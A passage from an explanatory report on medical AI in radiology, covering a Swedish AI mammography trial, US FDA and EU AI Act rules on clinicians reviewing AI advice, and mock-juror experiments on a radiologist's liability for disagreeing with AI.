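The task was very artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, whereas a radiologist has the scan. The physicians also had no reason to think that the AI was experimental, and in their daily work they are mostly expected to follow established classifications. But they got far better feedback than radiologists do. It came immediately, 60 times in a row, whereas a cancer that a radiologist and an AI both miss may not be discovered for a year or two. Practice will probably not teach clinicians where an AI fails unless somebody collects its errors and shows them to the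 clinicians, as in the training with 100 mammograms.

### Testing instead of explaining

If clinicians can't reliably spot an AI's errors, a system shown to work in a trial may be safer for patients than one that explains its output. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Afroogh and colleagues similarly prefer checking AI against real outcomes.

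The strongest example is the Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women, described by Conti (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial included a forcing step, in which radiologists looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks.

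Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, and they clearly did. AI also nearly halved the radiologists' reading work.

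Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. In the trial's early results, AI-supported screening found 244 cancers and standard screening found 203. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. Conti also points out that finding more cancers does not by itself prove that fewer women will die.

A radiologist also can't tell from a good average whether the output on the screen is right. The trial's figures imply that AI-supported screening failed to find a cancer in about 1.5 of every 1,000 women. Some of those cancers probably grew after the examination. If others were visible but the AI left them unmarked, its excellent record would have given the radiologist another reason to overlook them. Readers with AI did overlook more such cancers in the mammography experiment that Hall covered in July.

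The average is still the right figure for a screening programme deciding whether to adopt AI, because it includes the errors that nobody caught. A radiologist with one doubtful mammogram needs more than the average. The Swedish trial doesn't rule out that explanations could meet that need, because it didn't compare AI with and without them.

A trial also tests how the software is used, not just the software itself. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating such systems, emphasises that two systems with identical technical performance can produce different outcomes depending on how clinicians use them. For the same reason, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, rather than comparing AI with physicians. A clinic that bought the Swedish software but showed its marks from the start would be using it in a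 way that the trial did not test.

Randomisation matters because clinicians choose when to use AI. In the German screening programme, radiologists could already see the AI's "normal" tag in the list of waiting examinations. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI-supported viewer for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This would have put too many easy cases in the AI group, so the investigators had to adjust their analysis.

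Performance can also change when a system moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British screening service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The investigators then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed so much from the old ones that the investigators had to reset the score at which the AI recommended a recall.

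## Legal duties to review AI advice, and liability for disagreeing with it

Malpractice cases depend on what a clinician did for one patient, rather than on an AI's average performance in trials. American and European rules both rest on the assumption that clinicians can judge AI advice if they can see the basis for it. But in many of the experiments with heatmaps and written reasons, clinicians who saw the basis still followed wrong advice.

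### The American exemption for software that professionals can review

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), list four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or signals such as those from a heart monitor.
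2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Software that analyzes mammograms or CT scans fails the first condition, so it is regulated as a medical device no matter how good its heatmaps or other explanations are.

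For the fourth condition, the January 2026 FDA guidance recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it. The output should also show relevant patient facts and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example, software lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines. A physician can check that match against the record and the guidelines.

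This is close to the kind of explanation Fok and Weld favour, because checking it takes less effort than starting again. An AI that grades a mammogram has no guideline match to show, so it seems sensible to exclude image analysis from the exemption. But the fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let professionals do, not whether they succeed. The guidance says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but its recommendations for this condition do not include showing that physicians catch planted errors.

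Exempt software can also use the output of regulated software, because the FDA treats a summary of computer-aided detection results, such as the number of marks on an image, as medical information. If the marks are wrong, a physician could check the exempt program's reasoning against its inputs and find no error.

Under the guidance, a list of options counts as support for the professional's judgement, but a single specific answer counts as a directive and fails the third condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, however, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list may offer less protection than this implies, because radiologists who received five ranked diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues mostly followed the first one even when it was wrong.

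Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because, in the FDA's view, the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. An overlay on live surgical video would have trouble meeting the first condition as well as the fourth. The FDA bases its view of urgent decisions partly on automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure, citing a single conference paper from 2004. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports that claim, because time pressure made switches to a wrong answer larger but no more frequent.

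### European duties of oversight and explanation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed recommendations lowered scores even among physicians trained in AI.

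The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it goes on sale. But Article 14 does not yet apply to such devices. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines.

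Even after that date, the oversight duties might apply to a mammography system only indirectly if a separate European Commission proposal passes. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes the proposal, which would make the medical device rules the primary framework for such products.

When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the right applies only to systems on a separate list in the Act, which covers areas such as employment and education. The list includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so a woman whom a radiologist recalls after an AI flags her mammogram would normally not have this right. The right would also do little to prevent errors, because it belongs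 to the patient and applies after the decision.

### How mock jurors judge a missed abnormality

Neither set of rules specifies who is liable when a review fails. In the United States, malpractice law generally holds the physician responsible for negligence even when AI was involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) reports that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI.

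The figures come from an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the design and results. Two groups of 652 and 682 people read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many said no:

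| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI missed it too, jurors judged the radiologist about as they did when there was no AI.

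Error rates helped the defence considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, they lowered the share siding against the defence by only 5.6 and 7.1 percentage points. With about 135 people in each group, either change could be due to chance.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's view that people often think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. That fits the last row of the table but fits the third row less well, because an AI that is wrong on only 1% of the scans it clears sounds very reliable. Jurors may have concluded that if such a good system missed the bleed, almost anyone could have.

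In practice, a radiologist might have a stronger defence than the one the experiment's participants read. About four in five of the haemorrhage software's flags in the teleradiology service were false, compared with half in the experiment. It is uncertain whether that would persuade a real jury, because the participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors discuss the case and hear expert witnesses from both sides.

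### The incentive to act on a flag

The experiment shows the legal risk a radiologist might face for wrongly overriding an AI. A correct override brings no comparable benefit, because a patient without a bleed has no missed diagnosis to sue over. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that look normal to the radiologist, and two of those patients have a bleed. If the radiologist overrides every flag, those two patients could sue and cite the AI's warning. If the radiologist orders another scan for all 100, both bleeds will probably be found, but 98 patients will have had an unnecessary scan.

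Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, and some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment and in Del Gaizo's survey had similar legal concerns. An AI flag without a reason makes the problem worse because the radiologist has nothing specific to rule out.

The same pressure doesn't encourage radiologists to search unmarked areas more carefully. They could lose a lawsuit over a missed cancer before AI was introduced, and the mock jurors were no harsher when the AI had missed it too. Liability therefore does more to discourage radiologists from wrongly overriding the AI's flags than to prevent them from missing what the AI didn't flag.

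An earlier experiment suggests that following wrong advice may also be legally safer than rejecting correct advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

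Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German lay people. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German lay people |
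|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians in the third row, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

A physician who rejected the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice, so the low ratings in the second row don't isolate the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates that effect. Americans in 2020 rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for each dose. The two samples came from different survey panels, so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI. German lay people rated the unusual dose only 0.07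 points higher when the AI had recommended it.

Tobia and colleagues point out that participants were more lenient towards physicians who had followed AI advice that was wrong for the patient than towards those who had overridden correct advice. But this leniency protects physicians only after harm has occurred. A physician who is confident that the advice is wrong also has to consider that following it makes harm more likely, and Tobia and colleagues say that this can and should outweigh the legal incentive to follow it.

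### Whether a second look or a written reason helps

A radiologist may reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with AI by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment that Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist looked both before and after the flag.

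Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the images once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read them twice. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the added risk of liability for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or only about the extra reading.

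Jurors seem to value this routine more than its effect on accuracy would justify. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, committing to an answer first did little to improve veterinary radiologists' accuracy. Busy radiologists may also lack the time for a second look.

None of these experiments tested whether it helps to write down a reason for overriding the AI, though Bernstein and the law professor Brian Sheppard advised careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026). A note such as "flag matches a calcification, unchanged since last year" would show that the radiologist had taken the warning seriously, and jurors appear to reward signs of care. But if the note is wrong, it would also prove that the radiologist saw the correct warning and dismissed it.

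Rejecting an AI finding without noting why may be riskier for a radiologist where the finding stays on file. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. A jury could then see that the AI marked the bleed but have no record of why the radiologist disagreed.

### Who should bear the risk

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient despite proper use. It wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals or insurers that require physicians to use a particular product (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA's general principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

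Such a shield might not help the radiologist in the mock trials, because the harm came from the radiologist's own decision rather than the AI's advice. It could even increase the pressure to follow the AI, if it protects physicians who follow wrong advice but not those who override correct advice.

In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

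Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because hospitals have difficulty identifying flaws in opaque systems. Hashimoto and colleagues say that a hospital could be liable for installing or overseeing a system negligently, and a developer for defective design or failure to warn. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will be responsible for AI agents that act with less supervision.

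In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This gives developers a legal reason to leave final decisions to clinicians, whether or not those clinicians can detect the software's errors. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk.

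Some companies have begun to accept part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and it also wants them to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Radiologists could use the performance data in court, since jurors in the brain bleed case were much more lenient when they knew how often the AI's flags were false.
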